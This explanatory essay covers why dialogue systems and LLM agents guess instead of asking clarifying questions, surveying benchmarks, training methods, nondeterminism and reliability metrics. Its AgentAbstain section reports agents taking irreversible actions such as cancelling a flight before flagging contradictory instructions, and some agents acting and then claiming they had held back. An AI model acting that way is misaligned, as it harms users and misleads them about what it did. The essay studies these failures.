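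Designers also had to handle misheard words, so they used two kinds of confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the system repeats what it understood and waits for a yes or no: "You want Portland, Oregon. Is that right?" In implicit confirmation, it includes the same information in its next question: "Flights to Portland, Oregon. Which day?" If the system heard correctly, the caller says "Friday" and loses no time, but a caller who wants Portland, Maine, has to object instead of answering. Jurafsky and Martin note that explicit confirmation makes errors easier to correct but is slow and awkward.

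Callers can find it hard to correct a misheard place name because speech recognition software is worse at recognising corrections than ordinary sentences. Frustrated callers speak louder and stretch out their words, as in "I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston," and the software may get the city wrong again.

Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* compares the two approaches on an Italian telephone service for train times. In two trials in 1993, 35 people made 148 calls, some to a version that confirmed details explicitly and some to one that mostly confirmed them implicitly. Experts judged whether each of the system's utterances was appropriate, meaning that it gave the caller the right information, asked for something the system needed or tried to repair a misunderstanding. In the first trial, 77.6% of the explicit version's utterances were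 appropriate, compared with 49.2% of the implicit version's. In the second trial, the figures were 79.1% and 56.5%.

Explicit confirmation took longer. In a sample call to the explicit version, the system mistook Torino for Trento, asked several yes-or-no questions and offered a train only in its ninth turn. In a call to the implicit version, it mistook Milano for Merano and asked, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The caller answered, "No, I want to leave from Milano in the evening," and the system had offered a train by its fourth turn. Danieli and Gerbino chose these calls to illustrate where the extra time goes, so they don't measure the delay for a typical caller.

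The gap in the percentages probably overstates the benefit of explicit confirmation. The explicit version relied more on spelling and one-word answers, which are easier to recognise. It also asked many simple questions like "Do you want to go to Milano? Yes or No?", and each could count as another appropriate utterance. The recogniser got only 52.1% of words right in the first trial and 60.2% in the second, so there was a lot to correct. With a recogniser that rarely gets a city wrong, explicit confirmation would prevent fewer errors but take just as long.

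For this reason, some designers make the type of confirmation depend on how confident the system is that it recognised the caller's words correctly. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three confidence thresholds. Below the first, the system tells the caller that it didn't understand. Above the first it confirms explicitly, above the second it confirms implicitly, and above the third it doesn't confirm at all.

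This works for misheard words but can fail badly for ambiguous ones. If a caller says "Portland" on a clear line, the recogniser may assign the word a very high confidence score, and the system will skip the confirmation even though it hasn't established which Portland the caller means. Confirmation would help only if it named the state, since "When do you want to travel to Portland?" sounds correct to callers going to either city.

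A confirmation also covers only the details it mentions. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a caller asks to fly from Denver to New York on the morning of September 21 on United Airlines. The system reads back the cities and the date, followed by "Is that correct?" If the caller says yes, the system may still have misrecognized the airline or the time of day.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, took spoken booking further with its Communicator program, in which developers built systems that could arrange flights, hotels and rental cars in one call. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) describes test tasks based on a scenario in which a driver on the highway books a trip on a hands-free phone. A driver can't check a review page, so the caller and the system have to catch any mistake in conversation, and a long conversation distracts from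 driving. Callers could also change their minds about an earlier part of the trip, so a system might have to reopen a destination they had already confirmed.

Researchers kept transcripts of 1,684 calls made in 2001 to booking systems from eight organisations, including AT&T, IBM and MIT. A survey asked the callers whether they would want to use such a system in future, and *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* describes the response as "less than positive". The callers were judging the whole experience, so their answers don't show how much of their dissatisfaction came from confirmations.

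### A day to cancel

A US rule makes some booking mistakes cheap to correct. The Department of Transportation announced it in the Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (2011). The current wording, in the eCFR's *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*, requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to let the customer cancel it without penalty. This applies for at least 24 hours after the customer makes the reservation, if they make it a week or more before departure.

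The rule also applies to foreign airlines, which the U.S. Department of Transportation lists as carriers with scheduled passenger flights to and from the United States and at least one aircraft with 30 or more seats. The duty falls on the airline, so a traveller who books through an agency should find out how the agency handles cancellations. In its notice *U.S. Department of Transportation "U.S. DOT" 24 Hour Reservation Rule Requirement*, Cathay Pacific asks travel agencies to review its procedure.

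According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement*, an airline can choose whether to offer a free hold or free cancellation. With a free hold, someone unsure which Portland the traveller means can reserve the Oregon flight, ask, and pay if the answer is Oregon. With free cancellation, they can buy the ticket and get a refund if the answer is Maine. But a customer who pays immediately on an airline that offers only holds may have no right to cancel for free.

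The seven-day condition excludes many trips booked in a hurry. If the user in Chicago asks on Monday for a flight that Friday, the rule gives them no right to cancel. Some airlines may still let them cancel, but whoever makes the booking needs to check first.

Even when the rule applies, someone has to spot the mistake within a day. Gamson and Schipper found theirs on the plane, long after a 24-hour window would normally have closed. A traveller who notices in time gets the fare back but still has to buy a ticket to the right city, perhaps at a higher price. The emailed itinerary is therefore most useful if it names the state or country and the traveller reads it the same day.

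## Why language models answer instead of asking

A booking form can't search until the traveller picks an airport, but a language model can fill in the airport itself. To ask instead, the model has to recognise that "Portland" could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine, and then put the question to the user. It can fail at the first step by never considering Maine, or at the second by considering Maine but booking Oregon without asking.

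### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie tested the two abilities separately in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is a typical ambiguous question, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

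Ten models took two tests. In one, each model received a question with a definition of ambiguity and had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it received the question and had to answer it. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then labelled each response as containing an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4 flagged 15%. When told to answer, all ten models answered at least 85% of the ambiguous questions, and seven answered more than 95%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and seven models asked on fewer than 1%. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge but asked for clarification on 0.5% when told to answer.

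Many of the models called clear questions ambiguous too, although the paper's title suggests that they knew which questions were ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 62% of the clear questions, and 65% of a further set that annotators had rewritten to have only one meaning each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two kinds best, flagging 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they saw an ambiguity, most of them would also have pestered users about questions that were already clear.

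The few clarifying questions weren't well aimed either. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie repeated both tests, this time giving the models Wikipedia passages that a search had found for each question. With the passages, the models answered more accurately but asked clarifying questions even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. The researchers suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer, without checking whether it still had several.

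That can't be the whole explanation. With the passages, GPT-4o flagged fewer ambiguous questions (62%) but far fewer clear ones (36%), so it told the two apart better than before. The same is true of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the models therefore got better at recognising ambiguity but asked less. This is a bad sign for agents that look things up before acting, because a search that returns flights to Oregon may make an agent less likely to ask whether the user meant Maine.

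The test has some weaknesses. The instructions told the models to answer, which discourages asking. The labels had no category for stated assumptions, which some research agents use instead of questions. A reply that began "Assuming you mean the 1982 film" would therefore have counted as a plain answer. The labels are also inconsistent. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano found answers in 99.5% of responses to ambiguous questions, clarifying questions in 0.3% and no refusals, yet it labelled only 91.7% as containing only an answer. This seven-point error is larger than any model's rate of asking, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The overall pattern is still too strong to be a labelling mistake.

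The models are also old by the standards of 2026. The text lists six OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, two from the Claude 3.5 family and two from Qwen2.5. But an appendix labels accuracy figures for a variant of the test with the names of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so it is not entirely clear which Claude models produced each result.

### From answers to actions

A wrong answer about *Annie* does the user very little harm, but an agent with a credit card might reasonably be more careful. *AgentAbstain* tested newer models on 263 pairs of tasks with tools, in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair have the same set-up except for one change, which makes it right for the agent to act in one and wrong in the other. A pair built on the Chicago request might use "Portland, Maine" in one version and "Portland" in the other.

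An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. In the version where it should hold back, the agent must either ask for clarification or tell the user that it won't proceed. If the task involves an action that would change something, such as sending an email, the agent must also not take that action. Because a refusal counts as much as a question, the scores measure whether agents stop when they should, but not how well they ask.

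In one group of pairs, the change removes a detail the agent needs, and in another it makes the requested action ambiguous. The seventeen models averaged about 51% on missing details and 39% on ambiguous actions. The table gives scores for several of them.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 36.7% |
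| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 19.2% |

Each group has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair changes a score by about three points. Each model also attempted every task only once, so the order of the models could easily change in a second attempt. The gap between the two groups is more reliable because it appears in nearly every model. Like the *Minecraft* builders, the models handled missing details better than ambiguous ones.

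On the ambiguous pairs, the models usually completed the clear version but lost most of their points by also acting on the ambiguous one. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly held back on the ambiguous version in only about a third of the pairs whose clear version it had completed.

Across all eight kinds of problem in the test, the agents held back properly in 60% of the tasks where they should have. In 20% they neither stopped nor mentioned the problem. In 18% they did not take the harmful action but never explained why, so a user would see an unfinished task and no question to answer. In 3% they took the action and then told the user they had held back or couldn't go on. In one task with contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing out the contradiction.

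Human agents tend to check more carefully when more depends on the answer, but these models did not. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and in 61.8% of those that only called for a report.

Over successive versions, the Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were current in May 2026, so the scores may not apply to later models.

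### What training rewards

The usual explanation for this behaviour is how developers train models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show people several possible replies to a message, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce the kind of reply people chose. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters see the conversation only up to the replies they are comparing. A rater who compares "Which Portland?" with a complete itinerary can't see how much better the model's next reply would have been once the user answered, and may pick the itinerary because it looks finished.

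An automatic grader can create the same incentive. Suppose users ask for a flight to Portland, half of them meaning Oregon and half Maine, and the grader checks each reply against the ticket the user wanted. A model that guesses will score one half on average. A model that asks "Which Portland?" scores zero because it hasn't produced a ticket. If the grader scored the model only after the user had replied and the model had booked the flight, asking would score close to one.

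The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and Zhang and colleagues present it as speculation. Su and Cardie also attribute the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it to rewards, but their experiments measure the gap without testing its cause. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found training on ratings of single replies encourages models to sound overconfident. Overconfidence is a related fault, but a model could express doubt about an answer and still not ask a question.

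A direct test would compare how often a model asks before and after preference training. Another would show raters the same clarifying question and guess twice, once alone and once with the rest of the conversation, to see whether they change which one they prefer.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence about automatic graders, though the experiment had a different purpose. The researchers trained Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, on coding and web-research tasks. They used a language model to make the instructions vague and gave the agent a simulated user to question. In one version of the training, the agent earned a reward only for completing the task.

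The researchers measured the share of sessions that put little burden on the user. A session failed if the agent asked something the user couldn't easily answer, or if it guessed wrong without asking. Training on task success alone moved the share from 43.7% to 42.5% in coding and from 37.6% to 39.6% in research. So the agent did not learn to ask well from this kind of reward, but it did not clearly learn to stay silent either.

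The agent in that experiment could question a user and then still earn the full reward, which isn't possible when a grader scores a single reply. When Sun and colleagues rewarded the agent for completing tasks and following the user's preferences but did not penalise bad questions, it asked more and more questions that were hard to answer. Grading only the result may therefore lead an agent to ask too little or too much, depending on whether there is someone to ask and whether asking lowers the reward.

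### Judging a question by what follows

If raters undervalue questions because they see too little of the conversation, one remedy is to show them more of it. Zhang and colleagues did this with simulated users in place of human raters. They took factual questions for which annotators had found several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different simulated user wanted. For "What is the population of Portland?", one user would want the population of Portland, Oregon, and another that of Portland, Maine.

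The model first produces several candidate replies, some of them clarifying questions and one a direct answer. Each simulated user responds to each clarifying question, and the model then gives that user a final answer. The score of a clarifying question is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted:

score = (1/k) × Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer that user i wanted and ŷᵢ is the answer the model gave that user. EM, for exact match, is 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they aren't. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same answer.

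In the Portland example, answering with Oregon's population satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5. Asking "Which state?" scores 1 if the model can give both populations. If it can give only Oregon's, asking also scores 0.5, and the method breaks the tie in favour of the direct answer. This rule discourages questions that don't improve the result, including those whose answers the model couldn't use. Finally, the researchers train the model to make the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

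They tried this on three small models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored answers using F1, a 100-point scale that rises as a model gives more of the answers users wanted and fewer they didn't. When the models always asked, training on future turns raised the score from 25.9 to 32.8 for Llama 2, from 31.5 to 36.5 for Llama 3 and from 28.8 to 33.9 for Gemma. Versions that never asked scored between 21 and 25.

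Zhang and colleagues also ranked the same candidate questions with Starling, an existing reply-scoring model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Models trained on Starling's rankings scored 4.4 to 5.6 points lower than models trained on future turns. Llama 3 performed slightly worse after training on Starling's rankings than it did with no preference training.

This comparison is the best evidence in the paper for the proposed cause, but it supports only part of that cause. Starling was poor at choosing between clarifying questions, but the comparison does not show that Starling, or a human rater, prefers answers over questions. Besides seeing more of the conversation, the future-turn method had the advantage of being able to check the final answers against the ones the users wanted.

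The method taught Llama 2 much more about what to ask than about when to ask. The gains shrank when the model had to decide for itself whether to ask. It then asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 when it always asked. A version that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4. The model's decisions matched the human labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the random version. Its lead was larger, 61.9% to 55.4%, on a measure of whether a model answers directly when the question is clear and the model's answer would be right.

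Always asking raised the scores on clear questions too. With Llama 2, the model that always asked scored 38.3 on clear questions after training, while the one that never asked scored about 25. This gain may come partly from the simulated user, which has the answer the user wants. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. A person who asks for the population of Portland, Maine, doesn't know the figure and can't hint at it, so the extra question would only delay the answer.

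### Penalties for bad questions

Sun and colleagues addressed over-asking by giving the agent a penalty for questions that burden the user. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each task several times and the training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The full reward for an attempt has three parts:

R = R(task) + R(questions) + R(preferences)

The task reward measures whether the agent found the right answer or the right part of the code. The question reward adds 0.05 if every question was easy, meaning the user could answer it from the precise instructions that the researchers had hidden from the agent. It subtracts 0.1 for each question that the user had to think about but couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each question that would require the user to do some work, such as reading through the code. The preference reward adds another 0.05 if the agent follows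 the user's stated preferences, such as not being asked questions, and subtracts an amount for each violation.

The bonus for easy questions is tiny compared with the task reward, which can reach 1, so the agent gains from asking mainly because the replies help it finish the task. The penalties are large enough to make it selective, since a single question that makes the user look through the code can cancel half the reward for a perfect result.

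On the coding task, the agent's score for finding the functions that needed changing rose from 38.6 to 56.3, and the share of sessions that put little burden on the user rose from 43.7% to 75.6%. The gains in web research were smaller. The score for correct answers rose from 18.2 to 26.6, and the share of low-burden sessions rose from 37.6% to 47.7%. Without the question reward, the agent found the functions nearly as well, but only 37.8% of its coding sessions had a low burden, which is lower than before any training.

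The agent also learned to distinguish vague instructions from precise ones. The share of vague instructions it asked about rose from half to all in coding, and from 51% to 85% in research, while it still rarely asked about precise ones. However, the researchers had used a single language model to make the instructions vague. The agent may have learned to recognize that model's writing style, and people leave out details in less uniform ways.

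Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the trained agent, the original Seed-OSS and GPT-5, without telling them which was which. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the others. Participants said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions, and they more often complained that GPT-5 and the original model asked too few.

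But some participants found the trained agent's questions excessive or generic, or said that it kept repeating itself when they didn't have the details it asked for. It also asked them more high-effort questions than GPT-5 or the original model did, although it had rarely asked the simulated user such questions in training. The simulated user always had the precise instructions, so it could immediately give answers that a person might have to look up. Overall, participants gave ratings of 3.75 to the trained agent, 3.79 to GPT-5 and 3.45 to the original model. GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems and the trained agent 71%, so the trained agent's questions seem to have made up for much of the difference in ability.

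### A reward for what the user's reply adds

The penalties in that method depend on how hard a question is to answer, but an easy question can still be useless. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, which rewards each question according to how much the reply helps. CIGAsk also trains the model with reinforcement learning and a simulated user. It adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

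One of them, counterfactual information gain, compares two versions of the conversation, one with the user's reply and one without it. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, calculates how likely the correct answer is in each version:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

The training limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. Suppose the copy gives Oregon a probability of 0.8 and Maine 0.2. The agent asks "Which state?", the user replies "Maine", and the probability of Maine rises to 0.95. The gain is log(0.95/0.2), or about 1.56, so the reward is 0.47. If the user replies "Oregon" and its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the gain is only 0.17 and the reward is 0.05. If the agent asks a vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" and the user replies "I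 want to fly to Portland", the probabilities stay the same and the reward is zero. If a reply makes the correct answer less likely, the reward is negative.

The gain measures how useful a question was, so it can't be calculated for an attempt in which the model asked nothing. Li and colleagues therefore add a second reward, which depends on whether the model asked and whether annotators had labelled the request as ambiguous. For an ambiguous request, the model gets +0.3 if it asks and −0.3 if it doesn't. For a clear request, it gets −0.3 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't.

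These values favour asking. Asking gives the model 0.6 more reward than not asking when the request is ambiguous, and 0.3 less when it is clear. Counting this reward alone, asking has the higher expected value whenever the model assigns more than a one-in-three chance to the request being ambiguous. Training then rescales the rewards, so the actual threshold may differ.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial tables. In one example, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before training, the model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. After training, it asks which period the user means and finds the right figure.

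Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained the model on about 1,300 sample conversations that included clarifying questions, but it still never asked one in the test. Prompting the untrained model to choose between asking and answering didn't work either. It asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. The researchers then compared combinations of rewards. The answer score in the table is again F1, now on a scale from 0 to 1.

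| Rewards used in training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Correct answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answer and ambiguity reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The model in the top row could question a simulated user and earn the full reward for the answer it gave afterwards, but it still asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. This bears on the proposed cause, because letting the conversation continue was not enough to make the model ask. The ambiguity reward made most of the difference, and it requires someone to label each training question as ambiguous or clear.

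The full method also makes the model over-ask. Only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Given 1,000 questions with that mix, a model with the rates in the bottom row would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to a different model, Gemma 2 9B, it asked for clarification on about 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones, which would make about one in six of its clarifying questions unnecessary. They trained each model once, so the difference could come from the model or from chance.

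The results also depend on a simulated user that gives sensible replies. The researchers checked eight cases by hand for a weaker simulated user, and its reply matched the user's intention in only one. With that simulated user, the trained model asked for clarification on 46.2% of the ambiguous questions and its answer score fell to 0.677. When the model in training calculated its own information gain, instead of leaving this to the frozen copy, it asked for clarification on 23.3% of the ambiguous questions and scored 0.607.

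Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with two other training methods on PACIFIC. ACT, which trains a model on preferences between asking and answering, had a reported score of 0.681. SGP, which lets the developer set the penalty for asking a question, had a reported score of 0.726. With the same base models as those methods, CIGAsk scored 0.709 in the comparison with ACT and 0.774 in the comparison with SGP, although the test procedures were not identical. Li and colleagues also describe STaR-GATE, which trains a model on its own successful conversations but doesn't identify which question in a conversation helped.

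Finally, they tested the trained model on a sample of questions from NQ Open, which was not in its training data. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of them, which they take as a sign that it doesn't ask too often. But AmbigQA's questions come from NQ Open, and its annotators found more than half of them ambiguous. If the sample was similar, the model was asking too rarely. It had learned to ask which year or expense a user meant in a financial table, but most of that habit did not carry over to ordinary searches. An agent that books flights would probably need training on bookings, with some simulated travellers who mean Portland, Oregon, and others who mean Portland, Maine.

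## Different guesses on different runs

An agent that guesses instead of asking may not make the same guess every time. Given the same message, it might book a flight to Portland, Oregon, one day and to Portland, Maine, the next. A user who got the right ticket the first time would have no reason to expect a different one the second time.

Some invented probabilities show how misleading a few good results can be. Suppose an agent picks Oregon in 90% of runs and Maine in the other 10%, and that no run affects any other. The chance of getting Oregon twice in two runs is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For five runs it is:

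0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A developer who tested the agent five times would have about a 59% chance of seeing it book Oregon every time, and could easily conclude that it always does. A customer who used it for ten trips to Oregon would have a 65% chance of getting at least one ticket to Maine.

Now suppose that 90% of the people who ask for Portland mean Oregon, which is also an invented figure. An agent that always chose Oregon would be wrong for everyone who meant Maine, or 10% of the time. An agent that chose Oregon at random in 90% of runs might seem to reflect what its users want, but it would also be wrong for some of the people who meant Oregon:

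P(wrong) = P(user means Oregon) × P(agent picks Maine) + P(user means Maine) × P(agent picks Oregon)

P(wrong) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Out of 1,000 requests, 900 come from people going to Oregon and 100 from people going to Maine. The agent sends 90 of the Oregon travellers to Maine and 90 of the Maine travellers to Oregon. Compared with always choosing Oregon, choosing at random sends ten more Maine travellers to the right place but misdirects 90 Oregon travellers.

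The formula assumes that the agent's choice is unrelated to what the user means. An agent that picks Maine because the calendar shows a dinner there also gives different answers to the same words, but its answers vary with evidence of what the user means.

Consistency also helps only if the agent has settled on the city that more users mean. If users were evenly split, the agent would be wrong half the time no matter how it chose. If only 40% meant Oregon, an agent that always chose Oregon would be wrong 60% of the time, and one that chose it in 90% of runs would be wrong 58% of the time.

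### Random choices and rounding errors

The most obvious source of variation is sampling, the random choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). Developers control it with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a model that gives PDX a probability of 0.9 and PWM 0.1 picks PDX about 98.8% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

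An agent usually writes some text before it fills in the airport, so different runs can diverge at many points. On one run it may write that the user wants a cheap weekend away, and on another that Friday suggests a business trip. Each could make a different Portland more likely.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but the output can still change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

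An agent's reply to the same request can vary because the server processes requests from several users together to save time. The size of this batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change the result. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the agent's reply can also depend on how many people are using it. Engineers often attribute the variation to the many parts of a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this isn't the main cause, since repeating the same multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

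To measure the effect, the lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the difference is harmless here, but a booking agent's output could also differ at a place name.

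Rounding differences are tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly equal. If a model gives PDX 0.9 and PWM 0.1, rounding is very unlikely to reverse their order. But it could still change an unimportant word earlier in the reply, which could lead the model to a different line of reasoning.

How often outputs change depends heavily on the set-up. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight identical prompts produced a different output, starting at the 58th token. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) compared two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and test.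 Higher precision makes outputs much more consistent. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged with a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with a 32-bit one. These figures include any difference in the text, and most such differences wouldn't change an airport code.

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote replacement code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, producing 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the new code and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that has an average slowdown of about 34% and can also repeat the same random choices at higher temperatures.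 Even with this kind of code, the agent may choose a different Portland if the user types "flights to Portland, cheapest, Friday" instead of "Book me the cheapest flight to Portland on Friday", because the text is different.

### Changes in the search, the prompt and the model

Run-to-run consistency, as defined earlier, compares runs in the same circumstances, but in real use the circumstances also change. Fares move, flights sell out, and an airport lookup may list its matches in a new order. An agent that takes the first match may then pick the other Portland, and one that compares fares to both cities may switch when the other becomes cheaper. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input, and warns that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be with real services.

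An agent's unstated habits can also change when developers replace the model or edit the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say* with 60 requirements across three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its job and left out the rest. Automatic checks measured how often the replies met each requirement.

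In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were best at requirements about format (70.7%) and worst at those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning about bad weather. Choosing the right Portland is more like the weather warning than like formatting, because most city names don't need checking.

This ability to fill gaps was fragile. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the prompt left requirements out, 5.9% of them lost more than 20% in accuracy after an update, almost twice the share when the prompt stated them. With the same prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. Rewording the prompt also affected unstated requirements more than stated ones.

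Yang and colleagues list asking follow-up questions among the behaviours that a typical travel-advice prompt doesn't specify. An update could therefore change which Portland an agent picks and whether it asks first. This is an inference from their results, since the study didn't test ambiguous place names, and its models are now old.

Writing down every requirement can make models less likely to follow each one. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 together, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. A model may therefore fail to follow a rule such as "always ask which Portland" when the prompt contains many others.

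Changing the model can also change which destinations rank highest. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 US airports, then asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each destination. When the researchers repeated the question up to 20 times, each model's top choices settled quickly. But Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five in fewer than 13% of cases, and switching between them changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did.

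Those models predicted where a traveller would like to go, not which city a name refers to, and they wrote out probabilities instead of booking anything. The study still gives a reason to recheck an agent's default after a change of model, because ten runs of the old model that all chose Oregon are weak evidence of what the new one will choose.

### Every time or at least once

Developers who want to measure reliability need to score several runs of each task together. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

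For a task on which every run has the same chance of success, p, the two measures are:

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of five independent runs, the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%. Programmers use pass@k, where k is the number of runs, because they can use automatic tests to find code that works and discard the rest. It doesn't suit a task like booking travel, because a traveller can't buy five tickets and keep only the right one.

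Researchers don't know p, so they run a task n times, count c successes and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. That share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failures, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising the observed 0.9 to the fifth power would give 59%, but this method overstates reliability on average.

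The invented Portland figures show how much the choice of measure matters. Here 90% of the tasks have a user who means Oregon:

| Measure | Agent always picks Oregon | Agent picks Oregon in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 90% | 82% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 53% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 94% |

The erratic agent scores higher on pass@5 because 41% of the Maine travellers would get the right ticket at least once in five attempts. It scores far lower on pass^5 than the agent that always picks Oregon. But that agent fails every Maine traveller on every run, and its 90% score would be the same if it instead failed a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of all users on every run.

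*Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts the best-known result from *τ-bench*, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single run but only 25% on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must therefore have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A developer could learn more from identifying the tasks in each group than from either percentage.

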